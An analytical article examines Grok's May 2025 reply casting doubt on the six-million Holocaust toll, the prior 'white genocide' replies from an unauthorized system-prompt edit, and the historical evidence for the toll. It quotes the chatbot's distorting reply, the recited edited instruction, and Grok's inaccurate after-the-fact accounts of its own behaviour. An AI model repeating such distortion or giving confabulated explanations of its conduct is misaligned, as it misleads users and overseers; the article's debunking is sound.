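# Grok's questioning of the six-million Holocaust death toll in May 2025

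## Grok, its instructions and the "white genocide" replies of 14 May 2025

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. It has its own app and website and also answers questions publicly on X, formerly Twitter. On 15 May 2025, one of its answers on X expressed skepticism that Nazi Germany had murdered around six million Jews. The day before, Grok had brought up a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, television and kittens. xAI blamed those replies on an unauthorized edit to the bot's instructions, and in later posts Grok attributed the Holocaust answer to the same edit. Whether that is plausible depends on how such instructions can affect a chatbot's answers and how long the edited version was in use.

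### How the reply bot produces an answer

People on X ask Grok questions by tagging @grok under a post, often with something as short as "is this real?" It replies publicly in the thread, usually in under 450 characters (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). Users had got into the habit of asking it to settle arguments, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, so its replies often served as fact-checks.

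The bot runs on a large language model (Grok 3, in May 2025), a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. Training sets the model's weights, billions of numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next until the developer trains the model again. When someone tags the bot, the model receives a single long text. This text begins with the system prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language that the developer writes and the user normally never sees. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* gives the example of Microsoft's 2023 chatbot Sydney, whose system prompt told it to keep answers short and to decline jokes that could hurt a group of people. The posts in the thread, the user's question and any search results come after the system prompt. One Grok reply of 14 May, which VentureBeat reproduced, cited another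 user's post from the same day, which was too recent to be in the weights.

The model writes its reply in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. For each piece, it calculates how probable every candidate is given all the text so far, and the software then picks one partly by chance, a process called sampling. An early pick affects every later one, so the same question can get a cautious answer and then a reckless one minutes later, even if nothing has changed in between. A single strange reply is therefore weak evidence of new instructions, while the same strange remark under dozens of unrelated posts is stronger evidence.

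The system prompt is placed before every request, so anyone who edits it changes the bot's behavior for all users from the next reply on, and can undo the edit just as quickly. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns the fact-checking site PolitiFact, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". Changing the weights takes far longer, because a developer has to assemble examples of the answers it wants or a way to score answers, then run further training and check what else has changed. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that correcting even one false claim in a model's output, such as that people should eat a stone a day, would be slow and technically difficult.

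Before xAI had explained anything, Guzdial inferred from the replies that someone had edited the system prompt. Guzdial reasoned that a subtler change to the weights would have affected only answers to relevant questions, whereas this one made the bot ignore what people had asked. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt but did not rule out other causes. Clumsy extra training can make a model apply a newly learned pattern everywhere. Developers can also alter a model's internal features directly. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic located the features of its Claude model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them, after which Claude brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything. xAI later said that the system prompt had been changed, as Guzdial had inferred.

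### "Truth-seeking" and the instruction of February 2025

According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025), Musk has pitched Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to the "woke AI" of Google and OpenAI. Its answers have often contradicted Musk's own views on subjects including immigration and transgender issues. People at xAI had interfered with Grok's answers once before May 2025.

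In February 2025, soon after the release of Grok 3, users asked the bot who spread the most misinformation and had it display its reasoning. The reasoning included an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that someone had added the instruction. He blamed a former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and who had thought the change would help. He wrote that Musk had no part in it and that xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) described the change as unapproved. By xAI's account, one employee could therefore change what Grok told every user without a colleague's approval.

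Babuschkin's posts do not fully account for what happened afterwards. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) described tests from April in which Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said that the system prompt had stayed the same. The Decoder suspected further training or an adjustment to the probabilities of particular outputs. Different search results might also explain part of the change. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone called for openness about controls other than the system prompt.

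### The replies of 14 May

On Wednesday 14 May, a baseball podcast's account asked Grok for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, the Baltimore Orioles shortstop. The reply, which 404 Media printed, put Henderson's WAR (a measure of a player's overall value) at about 6.5, then moved in the next sentence to South Africa. It discussed "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid struggle song whose title refers to white farmers, and AfriForum, a group that regards farm murders as racially driven. It concluded that mainstream analyses offer no conclusive evidence of genocide.

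When another user asked whether a post about the pitcher Max Scherzer's pay was accurate, Grok's reply did not mention baseball, Czopek noted. Someone else asked where a photograph of a grassy landscape was taken. Grok could not tell, but it called farm attacks "real and brutal" and added that "distrust in mainstream denials of targeted violence is warranted", according to Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025). Yet its reply about a video of a kitten playing with water from a faucet opened with the statement that the genocide claim "lacks credible evidence", SiliconANGLE's *XAI’s chatbot Grok just went on the fritz* (2025) reported. NBC News found more than 20 such off-topic posts, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Short-Circuits With ‘White Genocide’ Rants*. The real number was probably higher, since someone was already deleting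 them.

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave Grok a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?", and it replied about South Africa. Golbeck told the Associated Press that someone had "hard-coded" the answer, because chatbot output normally varies and these replies kept making nearly identical points. The replies did repeat the same points, but their conclusions ranged from nearly endorsing the "white genocide" claim to flatly denying it. That looks more like the result of an instruction that conflicted with the model's other information than like a stored answer. Some replies stated that xAI had instructed the bot to accept white genocide as real. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) quoted one that then asked for primary evidence, and The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk’s chatbot Grok linked unrelated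 queries to 'white genocide'* quoted another that said "I'm skeptical of all narratives here". The Holocaust reply used similar language a day later.

Little evidence supports the claim of a white genocide in South Africa. A South African court found in February 2025 that no such genocide was taking place, and PinkNews' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot loses it* (2025) quoted the court's description of the idea as "clearly imagined". Farm attacks do happen, and some of the victims are white, but Czopek found no evidence that the state had sponsored or organized killings of white farmers, and experts rejected the word "genocide". Some of Grok's replies gave figures, including 47 to 49 farm murders a year in 2018–2020 and 12 farm deaths in 2024. These figures cannot substitute for police statistics, because they came from a chatbot that was malfunctioning that day.

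The subject was in the news that week. On 12 May, 59 Afrikaners, members of the white minority that had governed South Africa under apartheid, arrived in the United States as refugees. Trump had suspended refugee programs and halted arrivals from elsewhere, but made an exception for Afrikaners, whom the State Department described as a "vulnerable group facing unjust racial discrimination". Trump spoke of a genocide, which the South African government strongly denied. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had been making the same accusation on X.

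On Tuesday 13 May, Musk shared a post claiming that each of the white crosses lining a South African road stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it answered that the crosses commemorate farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. Grok was therefore correcting a claim of this kind the day before the "white genocide" replies began, which fits a sudden edit to its instructions better than a gradual change in the model. A busy news week does not explain Grok's reply to the kitten post.

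### When the replies stopped

xAI dated the edit to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, or 6:15 a.m. Eastern. (Its statement said "PST". California was on daylight time in May, so a literal reading would make it an hour later.) Some reports imply an earlier start. The Daily Beast had the replies running since at least Tuesday, and Axios mentioned screenshots from "the past few days" that it could not immediately verify. Since people were asking Grok about the crosses on Tuesday, these accounts may have swept in some replies that were on topic.

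By most accounts, Aric Toler, a journalist at The New York Times, was the first to publicly flag the replies. The identification number of his post, which Hip-Hop Wired linked, encodes a posting time of 1:29 p.m. Eastern. By then the edit had been live for about seven hours. 404 Media wrote that the replies went on "all afternoon", and CNBC's reporters could get similar ones from several accounts, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025).

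It is harder to establish when the replies stopped, partly because the deletion of old replies is better documented than the end of new ones. The Daily Beast reported that most of the posts were gone by Wednesday afternoon. SiliconANGLE, in an article last updated at 9:51 p.m. Eastern, wrote that the company was removing replies in which the bot tried to explain its behavior. Quartz found that nearly all of the off-topic posts had disappeared by Thursday morning.

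Platformer and 404 Media both wrote that Grok returned to normal within a few hours. They must have been counting from when people noticed, because the edit was already seven hours old when Toler posted. According to the Associated Press, Golbeck ran the dog-show test "before the fixes were made Wednesday". Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'* (2025) reported that the replies were still appearing on Wednesday night. It also quoted a statement from Grok that xAI had fixed the fault by "late May 14". That timing fits the other reports but deserves little weight, because the same statement attributed the fault to a training update, while xAI attributed it to the system prompt.

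In the reply that VentureBeat published, Grok said that xAI had instructed it on white genocide. The reply cited a post stamped 17:57 on 14 May, so Grok must have written the reply after that. The stamp has no time zone. It would mean 1:57 p.m. Eastern if it is in Universal Time, or 8:57 p.m. Eastern if it is in Pacific time. The reply does not prove that the edit was still in force, because Grok was answering a question about the episode and could have picked up the story of the instruction from other people's posts.

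When CNBC asked Grok on Wednesday whether someone had programmed it to discuss white genocide, it answered that it appeared to have been given such an instruction. By Thursday morning it denied any such programming, and Fortune (2025) found the problem apparently resolved by 11:08 a.m. Eastern. The off-topic replies therefore most likely ended on Wednesday evening, Eastern time, some twelve to eighteen hours after the edit, and the reports place their end no later than 11:08 on Thursday morning. xAI gave the hour of the edit but not of its removal. The end of the South African replies dates that removal only roughly, because a bot can stop volunteering a subject while some of the altered wording remains in its system prompt, or because its developer has blocked such replies in another way.

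## What Grok said about the Holocaust on 15 May, and how the death toll is known

On Thursday 15 May, the day after the South African replies, an X user asked Grok, "How many Jews did Hitler kill?" Calcalist printed the question and the full reply in *Musk's Grok AI doubts Holocaust death toll*. This time Grok answered the question it was asked. It gave the usual figure of six million and then cast doubt on it.

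### The reply and its first reports

In its reply, Grok called the question "a serious one" and wrote that historical records, "often cited by mainstream sources", "claim" a figure of "around 6 million Jews". This wording makes a research finding sound like one side's version. Grok dated the murders to 1941–1945, which were the years of systematic killing, but Germans had already killed at least 7,000 Jews in occupied Poland in late 1939, according to the *FAQs* of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial and research center.

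Grok cast doubt on the death toll in its third sentence, saying it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence". Primary evidence means documents and testimony from the time or from people who were there. Grok had just attributed the figure to historical records, which are primary evidence, so the reply contradicts itself. Grok's reason for doubt was that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". That is true of numbers in general, but here it implies that somebody manipulated this one, and Grok did not say who or how.

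In the last sentence of its response, however, Grok called the scale of the tragedy "undeniable" and wrote of "countless lives lost to genocide, which I unequivocally condemn". It accepted that the genocide had happened and offered no lower death toll of its own.

Rolling Stone reported the reply first, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot blames ‘programming error’ for Holocaust denial* (2025). The Independent and Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) both date it to Thursday, 15 May. Futurism (2025) placed the exchange "over the weekend" (17 or 18 May), but that is too late, because Mediaite quoted a Friday post in which Grok, answering another user, attributed its skepticism to the 14 May change. The Independent found that by Sunday Grok was answering such questions with six million and citing "extensive historical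 evidence".

### What the Germans recorded

Futurism wrote that the chatbot was "straight-up lying" about the lack of primary evidence. The chatbot's statement was false, but Futurism was mistaken in saying that Germany had kept the Nazi archives "in their totality". As they began to lose the war, the Nazis dug up mass graves, burned the corpses and tried to destroy their paperwork, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?*. Hundreds of thousands of pages recording deaths survived, but no single German document covers every death, so historians have had to assemble the total from many partial records.

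Some of these records are the killers' own reports of shootings. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, SS units called Einsatzgruppen began shooting Jewish men, and from August they and other German forces killed women and children as well. The Holocaust History Project's *The Six Million Figure* puts the number of Jews the Germans reported shooting in the occupied Soviet Union at about a million, and concludes that no total below a million is credible. The reports are not precise, and Jacob Robinson, who compiled one of the standard estimates, considered them less exact than the figures for deportations from countries such as France and the Netherlands.

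Other records cover the genocide as a whole. *Statistical Report on the “Final Solution,” known as the Korherr Report* (Korherr, 1943) is an accounting of what its title page called the "Final Solution of the European Jewish Question". Richard Korherr, the statistician of SS head Heinrich Himmler, gave it to Himmler on 23 March 1943. DocsTeach's *German Report*, a record from the US National Archives, describes it as an estimate of how many Jews had gone to their deaths and how many remained in Europe. Adolf Eichmann, who ran the deportations, later testified that the report had made his job much easier. The report was a state secret written for the man in charge of the killing, which counts against the suspicion that the figures serve a "political narrative".

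The most exact of these documents is a radio message from Hermann Höfle, an SS officer in Lublin, to the security police in Kraków. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park intercepted it during the war, but it lay unnoticed in the archives until 2000, and The National Archives in London does not know whether anyone at the time understood it. Höfle was reporting on Operation Reinhard, the code name for the murder of the Jews in German-occupied central Poland. In the transcript, The National Archives' *The Hoefle Telegram*, he listed arrivals at four camps up to 31 December 1942, identifying each camp by a letter:

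| Letter | Camp | Arrivals to the end of 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| L | Lublin (Majdanek) | 24,733 |
| B | Belzec | 434,508 |
| S | Sobibor | 101,370 |
| T | Treblinka | 71,355 (should be 713,555) |
| | Höfle's total | 1,274,166 |

The Treblinka entry, 71,355, is missing a digit, and with it the column adds up to only 631,966. Witte and Tyas's *A New Document on the Deportation and Murder of Jews* (2001) corrects the entry to 713,555, which gives exactly the total that Höfle sent. Höfle counted arrivals, not deaths, but Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka existed to kill the people brought there by train. The museum's present figure for Belzec, about 435,000, is almost identical to Höfle's. Its figures for Sobibor (at least 167,000) and Treblinka (about 925,000) are higher than his because the killing there went on into 1943.

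This one message documents more than a fifth of the six million deaths, and it is the kind of evidence that Grok's reply implied was missing.

### Comparing populations before and after

Historians also use a second method, which does not depend on the killers' reports. They take the number of Jews in a country before the war and subtract those who survived there and those who escaped. In the Soviet Union, for example, about 2.1 million Jews lived in the areas that Germany later occupied, not counting refugees from Poland. Around a million of them fled or joined the Soviet army, and the Germans killed virtually all the rest, which gives a death toll of 1.0 to 1.1 million.

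The *Encyclopedia of the Holocaust* repeated this exercise country by country, with scholars covering the places they knew best. Yad Vashem's *Estimated Jewish Losses In The Holocaust* reproduces the results. From a prewar population of about 9.8 million, the scholars estimated between 5,596,029 and 5,860,129 deaths. The final digits come from adding the country figures and do not reflect real precision. The scholars could give an exact figure for Norway, where 762 of 1,700 Jews died. Poland and the Soviet Union account for about seven in ten of the deaths and about three quarters of the gap between the low and high totals.

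Several things make the count inexact. Borders moved during the war, and refugees can appear in the figures of two countries. The Nazis also murdered Christians whom they classed as Jews but who were left out of prewar statistics on the Jewish population. In Poland, many survivors looking for relatives registered with one Jewish community after another. According to the encyclopedia, its figure for Polish survivors was therefore probably too high, which would make its figure for Polish deaths too low. The encyclopedia put the overall error at no more than a few percent.

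Simply subtracting the postwar population from the prewar one can also count too many victims. The Holocaust History Project gives the example of an old man who died in his bed in Paris the morning after the Germans invaded. He would be missing from a postwar count but was not a Holocaust victim. For this reason, Raul Hilberg, the author of *The Destruction of the European Jews*, tried to count only people who died under Nazi control.

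### The sum and the range of estimates

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum breaks the total down by where and how people died. The Germans and their collaborators murdered about 2.7 million Jews at five killing centers: Auschwitz-Birkenau, Treblinka, Belzec, Sobibor and Chełmno. They killed about 2 million in mass shootings and related massacres at more than 1,500 places in eastern Europe. Between 800,000 and 1 million more died from hunger, disease and brutality in ghettos, labor camps and concentration camps. At least 250,000 died elsewhere, including in riots, in individual executions and on forced marches. These figures add up to between 5.75 and 5.95 million. The last figure is a minimum, so "six million" is a fair rounding.

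Individual historians have come out somewhat higher or lower. The estimates below are those that Yad Vashem and the Holocaust History Project report.

| Historian | Estimate of Jewish deaths |
|---|---|
| Gerald Reitlinger | 4.2–4.5 million |
| Raul Hilberg | 5.1 million |
| Wolfgang Benz and colleagues | 5.29–6 million |
| Yisrael Gutman and Robert Rozett | 5.59–5.86 million |
| Jacob Robinson | 5.82 million |
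| Jacob Lestchinsky | 5.96 million |

Reitlinger's estimate is the outlier, and the Holocaust History Project mentions others as high as seven million. Yad Vashem says that all serious research puts the number between five and six million. Hilberg reached 5.1 million both from population figures and by adding up deaths in the camps, ghettos and killing sites. These two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is a good reason to trust the order of magnitude.

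The round figure of six million is usually traced to Eichmann, but it does not rest on his word alone. Yad Vashem has also collected the names of somewhat more than 4.7 million victims, according to its FAQs.

In follow-up posts, Grok mentioned a debate about exact figures. The actual debate is over whether the total was nearer to five million or six, and each estimate rests on evidence. In its original reply, Grok did not identify a census that was wrong or a camp whose figure was too high. The Holocaust History Project calls it "pure handwaving" to argue that the number could easily be far lower because nobody knows it exactly.

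Holocaust deniers often use the one real case of a politically convenient number, the Auschwitz memorial's old figure of 4 million people killed at the camp. The memorial later cut this communist-era estimate to about 1.5 million on the strength of historical research. The revision did not lower the six million total, because that total cannot have included 4 million Jews killed at Auschwitz. Added to the 2 million Jews whom the Germans and their collaborators shot, they would already make six million, leaving no deaths at Treblinka, at Belzec or in the ghettos.

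### Denial or distortion?

Much of the press called the reply Holocaust denial. The Intercept (2025) wrote that Grok had "dabbled in Holocaust denial", and Mediaite and The Independent used the word "denial" in their headlines. Calcalist called it "Holocaust revisionism". In a July letter to Musk, a group of US lawmakers counted the reply among Grok's antisemitic comments (U.S. Senate, 2025).

The Independent backed up its headline with the US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial, which it said covers "gross minimisation of the number of the victims". The department shares this definition, which has no legal force, with the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body to which the United States belongs. According to IHRA, its then 31 member countries adopted the definition in Toronto on 10 October 2013.

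IHRA's *Working definition of Holocaust denial and distortion* lists gross minimization "in contradiction to reliable sources" as the second of five examples of distortion, rather than as denial. Grok did not claim that the Holocaust never happened, which is mainly what the definition means by denial. Nor did it cast doubt on the gas chambers, the mass shootings or the intent behind the killing, which the definition says may also be denial.

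The boundary between the two headings is not entirely clear. The definition opens by describing denial as discourse that denies the reality "and the extent" of the extermination, and a death toll is surely part of its extent. The definition also says that accusing Jews of exaggerating the Holocaust for political or financial gain is a form of denial. When the alliance adopted the text, one supporter told The Jerusalem Post (*IHRA agrees on new definition of Holocaust denial*) that it would make anyone who said only two million Jews had died a denier.

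However, IHRA's later guide, *Understanding Holocaust Distortion* (2021), gives almost that example, a claim that the number of victims was "several million less" than about six million, and classes it as distortion. The guide describes distortion as acknowledging parts of the Holocaust as fact while excusing, minimizing or misrepresenting it. A speech on behalf of the United States, printed in the legal magazine JUSTICE, used the same two descriptions, so the distinction is familiar to American officials too.

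"Distortion" is therefore the better word for the reply, because Grok misrepresented the evidence by treating one of the best-documented crimes in history as short of documents. The clause that The Independent picked out, on gross minimization, is hard to apply because Grok named no lower number. The hint about political manipulation brings the reply closest to denial, since deniers make the same accusation, but they usually say whom they are accusing and Grok did not. The label applies whether or not a chatbot can intend anything. The guide says that some distortion comes from ignorance, and it warns that distortion can lend legitimacy to more dangerous forms of hate whatever the motive.

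## The explanations given by xAI and by Grok, and how well they fit

xAI explained the South African replies in a post on X on the evening of 15 May, US time. The explanation for the Holocaust reply came from Grok, in later posts of its own, and some accounts then credited it to the company.

### xAI's statement

xAI called the matter an incident with "our Grok response bot on X yesterday". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reproduced this opening, and IT-Online reprinted most of the rest. According to xAI, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which broke the company's internal policies. xAI did not name the topic, quote the added text or identify the person responsible.

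The company announced three measures:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Whoever made this edit had circumvented the existing review process.
- It would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed.

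Few competitors published their prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, found that Anthropic had been publishing the prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind published none for their leading systems. xAI promised stricter review three months after the unapproved change in February.

The reprinted text does not mention the Holocaust or when xAI removed the edit. However, a Bloomberg report in TechCentral described the change as reversed, and The Decoder wrote that xAI had restored the previous version of the prompt.

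### The timing of the reply

Grok's Holocaust reply was already public when xAI posted its statement, according to the two posts' identification numbers, which encode when each was created. Dividing an identification number by 2^22 (4,194,304) and dropping the remainder gives the milliseconds from a fixed moment in November 2010 to the post's creation. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 to the result gives the milliseconds since the start of 1970, the usual zero point for computer clocks.

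In their July letter to Musk, the US lawmakers linked to the Holocaust reply and to xAI's statement (U.S. Senate (2025)). The number in the reply's link, 1923015824228614649, converts to a posting time of 14:01:15 Universal Time on 15 May, or 10:01 a.m. Eastern. This matches press reports that the reply was posted on Thursday. The number in the statement's link, 1923183620606619649, converts to 9:08 p.m. Eastern the same day.

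Grok therefore posted the reply about 28 hours after the edit (27 if xAI really meant standard time), and xAI published its statement 11 hours after that. The statement described an incident "yesterday", meaning Wednesday's replies. xAI may not have known about Thursday's reply, or may have chosen to leave it out.

The lawmakers nevertheless wrote that xAI had blamed the Holocaust comment on an "unauthorized modification", citing this statement in a footnote. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, also reported that xAI blamed the reply on the earlier change. Both seem to have wrongly attributed Grok's explanation to xAI. The Decoder wrote on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the change and the reply were connected. Musk does not appear to have commented on the Holocaust reply.

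### Grok's explanations

On Friday 16 May, a user asked Grok why it had doubted the death toll. In a reply that Mediaite quoted, Grok said "an unauthorized change to my programming" on 14 May had made it "question mainstream narratives". It said the change was "corrected by May 15" and that Nazi records and survivor testimony supported the figure of six million.

Futurism (2025) printed two more of these follow-up posts. One called the episode a "programming error, not intentional denial" and claimed that xAI had described it as "a rogue employee's action". The other defended the original answer as "nuanced, not skeptical, aligning with historical debates". That is wrong, because the original contained the words "I'm skeptical of these figures". Academics debate only the exact number, and Ashifa Kassam of The Guardian also objected to the suggestion that they were still debating the total,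 in a passage quoted in *Grok Goes Bonkers Part 2* (Simanaitis, 2025).

These posts are weak evidence of what caused the reply. When Grok wrote them, it had no record of the calculations behind its earlier answer, and it could not look up a system prompt that xAI had since replaced. It had only its weights, the current prompt, the thread and any search results, which by Friday could include xAI's statement and a day of news coverage. Language models also usually give a plausible cause when a user asks why they said something.

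Grok's use of the phrase "rogue employee" suggests that it was piecing its account together from what others had written. Journalists used the phrase, and Engadget applied it to the February incident, but it does not appear in the reprinted text of xAI's statement. The dates in the follow-up posts also leave it unclear whether the edit could have affected the Holocaust answer. If "corrected by May 15" means that the edit was gone before Thursday began, it was not in the prompt when Grok answered at 10:01 that morning. If xAI removed it later that day, the explanation remains possible.

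### The instruction Grok recited to Tufekci

A more useful statement from Grok dates from Wednesday, when the edit may still have been in force. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton sociologist and New York Times columnist, asked Grok about its instructions. *Grok Goes Bonkers Part 1* (Simanaitis, 2025) reports that it took "a series of prompts" before Grok produced what it called a verbatim passage from its system prompt.

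Defector's *Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer* printed the passage in full. The passage told Grok to accept "white genocide" in South Africa as real and to treat farm attacks and the "Kill the Boer" chant as racially motivated. Grok was to acknowledge that the issue was complex but reflect this view in its answers "even if the query is unrelated". It was also to "highlight the need for more primary data while remaining skeptical of mainstream narratives" that dismissed the claims, and not to condone or support violence or genocide.

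The passage would explain Wednesday's replies very well, including those that mixed endorsement with doubt. It also fits xAI's description of an order to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok had revealed a real instruction before, in February.

But Tufekci warned that it was "just as possible" that Grok had invented the instruction. A model that has been writing about South Africa all day can, when pressed for the instruction behind it, produce one that fits. Grok also told Tufekci that the text "was intended to shape my responses across various topics", which sounds more like commentary than text copied from a prompt. Another reply that day, also quoted in Defector, referred to accepting the genocide as real "based on provided facts". The passage Grok recited contains no list of facts, so either the passage was incomplete or the phrase was imprecise.

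AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* added that some people suspected the order had reached Grok through a peripheral tool rather than the system prompt. xAI said the edit was made to the reply bot's prompt, which makes that less likely. However, the link between the edit and the Holocaust reply depends on the edit's wording, which xAI has not confirmed. The company described an order about one political topic, and the only source for a general instruction to distrust mainstream accounts is Grok's own posts.

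### The prompts that xAI published

xAI put its first set of prompts on GitHub by 16 May. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), a post on a Chinese developer site, preserves four files from that day in English and Chinese.

The prompt for the ordinary chat assistant mostly covers product information and has no line about skepticism. The prompt for DeepSearch, a mode that searches the web at length before answering, allows "absolute statements" only on uncontroversial subjects where Grok is certain, and calls for phrases such as "research suggests" on sensitive ones. The prompt for a button that explains posts on X instructs Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary" while staying objective and prioritizing peer-reviewed research.

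The reply bot had its own prompt, which begins with a request for a "balanced and neutral" response. Among practical rules, such as a 750-character limit, is the sentence "You are extremely skeptical." The next sentence instructs Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". The prompt also instructs Grok to hold only to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality" and to express uncertainty when it is unsure.

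The file also shows that the bot worked in two steps. The first step produced an analysis of the post, which the software inserted into the prompt for the final reply. The prompt tells Grok to treat the analysis as a "first-pass internet search" and adds, "The results are NOT your beliefs." This is sensible advice for a rumor on X, but the prompt does not distinguish a claim in a newspaper from the findings of eighty years of historical research. It therefore encourages the model to report the established number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust and then distance itself from it.

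These files may not be exactly what Grok received on Thursday morning. xAI published them at least 11 hours after the Holocaust reply, and they are templates with gaps that the software fills in for each request. The reply bot's file also lacks the instructions for the earlier step. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows such prompts closely, later found that xAI updated the collection by hand and that a line the company quoted in July had never appeared there. However, The Decoder reported that xAI went back to the previous version, which suggests that the published wording, or something close to it, was in use before and after the edit.

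### Comparing the wording

The Holocaust reply has phrases in common with both texts.

| Holocaust reply | Instruction recited to Tufekci | Published reply-bot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "often cited by mainstream sources" | "mainstream narratives that dismiss these claims" | "mainstream authority or media" |
| "I'm skeptical of these figures" | "remaining skeptical" | "extremely skeptical" |
| "without primary evidence" | "more primary data" | No close match |
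| "political narratives" | "mainstream narratives" | No close match |
| "genocide, which I unequivocally condemn" | "Do not condone or support violence or genocide" | No close match |
| Gives the usual figure, then a separate view of its own | No close match | "The results are NOT your beliefs" |

Judged only by vocabulary, the instruction Grok recited is the better match, mainly because of the word "primary". The condemnation is weaker evidence, since chatbots routinely condemn atrocities without being told to. If Grok made up the instruction, the resemblance would also be weak evidence, because the same model, with the same habits of phrasing, would have written both texts.

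New York Times reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to Grok through xAI's programming interface, adding the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that, with the prompt of 16 May, Grok would not say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, because it could not answer "without neutral statistics". That is close to refusing to accept a figure "without primary evidence", and it happened under the approved prompt. The parallel rests on a single answer on a far more disputable subject than the Holocaust death toll, and the model the reporters used may have differed from the one that ran on X in May. Still, the answer shows that Grok could demand better evidence without the 14 May edit.

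### Was it the edit?

The Decoder suggested that the Holocaust reply was a side effect of the edit. In its account, Grok was told to be broadly skeptical of mainstream narratives and applied this to a subject that nobody at xAI had in mind. Models do apply instructions more broadly than intended. But the instruction Grok recited was narrower than The Decoder's paraphrase, since it concerned only narratives that dismiss claims about South Africa.

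The reply also lacks the most conspicuous effect of the edit. Grok had supposedly been told to bring up "white genocide" even when a question had nothing to do with it, but it did not mention South Africa when answering this question about a genocide. The off-topic replies had most likely stopped the evening before the Holocaust reply. At the latest, they had stopped by 11:08 a.m. Eastern, only about an hour after it.

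The edit could still have played a part if xAI removed it in stages, for example by deleting the order about South Africa but leaving the sentence about primary data and mainstream narratives. That sentence would then have mentioned "these claims" with no claims before it, and the model might have applied it to everything. Nothing rules this out, but the only evidence for it is the shared wording. It also fits poorly with the report that xAI restored the earlier prompt, unless the restoration came after 10 a.m. on Thursday.

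### Was it the standing prompt?

The approved prompt could explain the answer without assuming that any of the unauthorized change was still in place. If the published version is accurate, Grok's prompt included an instruction to be extremely skeptical when the user asked about the death toll. Some of Grok's odd phrases from Wednesday, such as "I'm skeptical of all narratives here", may come from the same instruction.

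The main difficulty is that Grok went back to answering normally while the "extremely skeptical" line was apparently still in its prompt. Mediaite found it answering normally on Friday, as did The Independent on Sunday, and on 21 May The Decoder reported that it was using mainstream academic sources on the Holocaust. 大林AI (2025), in *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习*, reproduced the reply bot's prompt on 25 May with the line unchanged, although the author may have copied it some days earlier. If Grok could give the right answer with this line in its prompt, the line cannot have been enough on its own to produce the wrong one.

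It could still have made a wrong answer more likely. Mediaite, Futurism and The Independent all quote the same reply, whereas on Wednesday NBC News had found more than 20 off-topic posts. An instruction that rarely caused a wrong answer would produce this pattern. The later correct answers do not show that xAI had removed the cause, because from Friday on, a search for Grok and the Holocaust would have returned articles explaining why the reply was false. xAI may also have intervened without changing the published prompt, as Futurism suspected.

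### Context, chance and training

The thread and the search results could have pushed Grok in the same direction. "How many Jews did Hitler kill?" is a neutral question, but the model would also have received any posts above it, and Holocaust deniers are easy to find on X. If the first step had gathered some of their posts, the final step might have included their doubts without attributing them. The press reports focus on the question and the answer, so they don't show whether this happened.

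Random sampling must also have played some part. This is compatible with the other explanations, because the prompt and the thread determined how likely each possible reply was. A bot that answers a very large number of questions in public will eventually give some unlikely answers. Once Grok had written "However, I'm skeptical", it had to give a reason. Writers who are skeptical of the six million figure tend to be deniers, so the reasons a model has learned to produce after those words are likely to be theirs.

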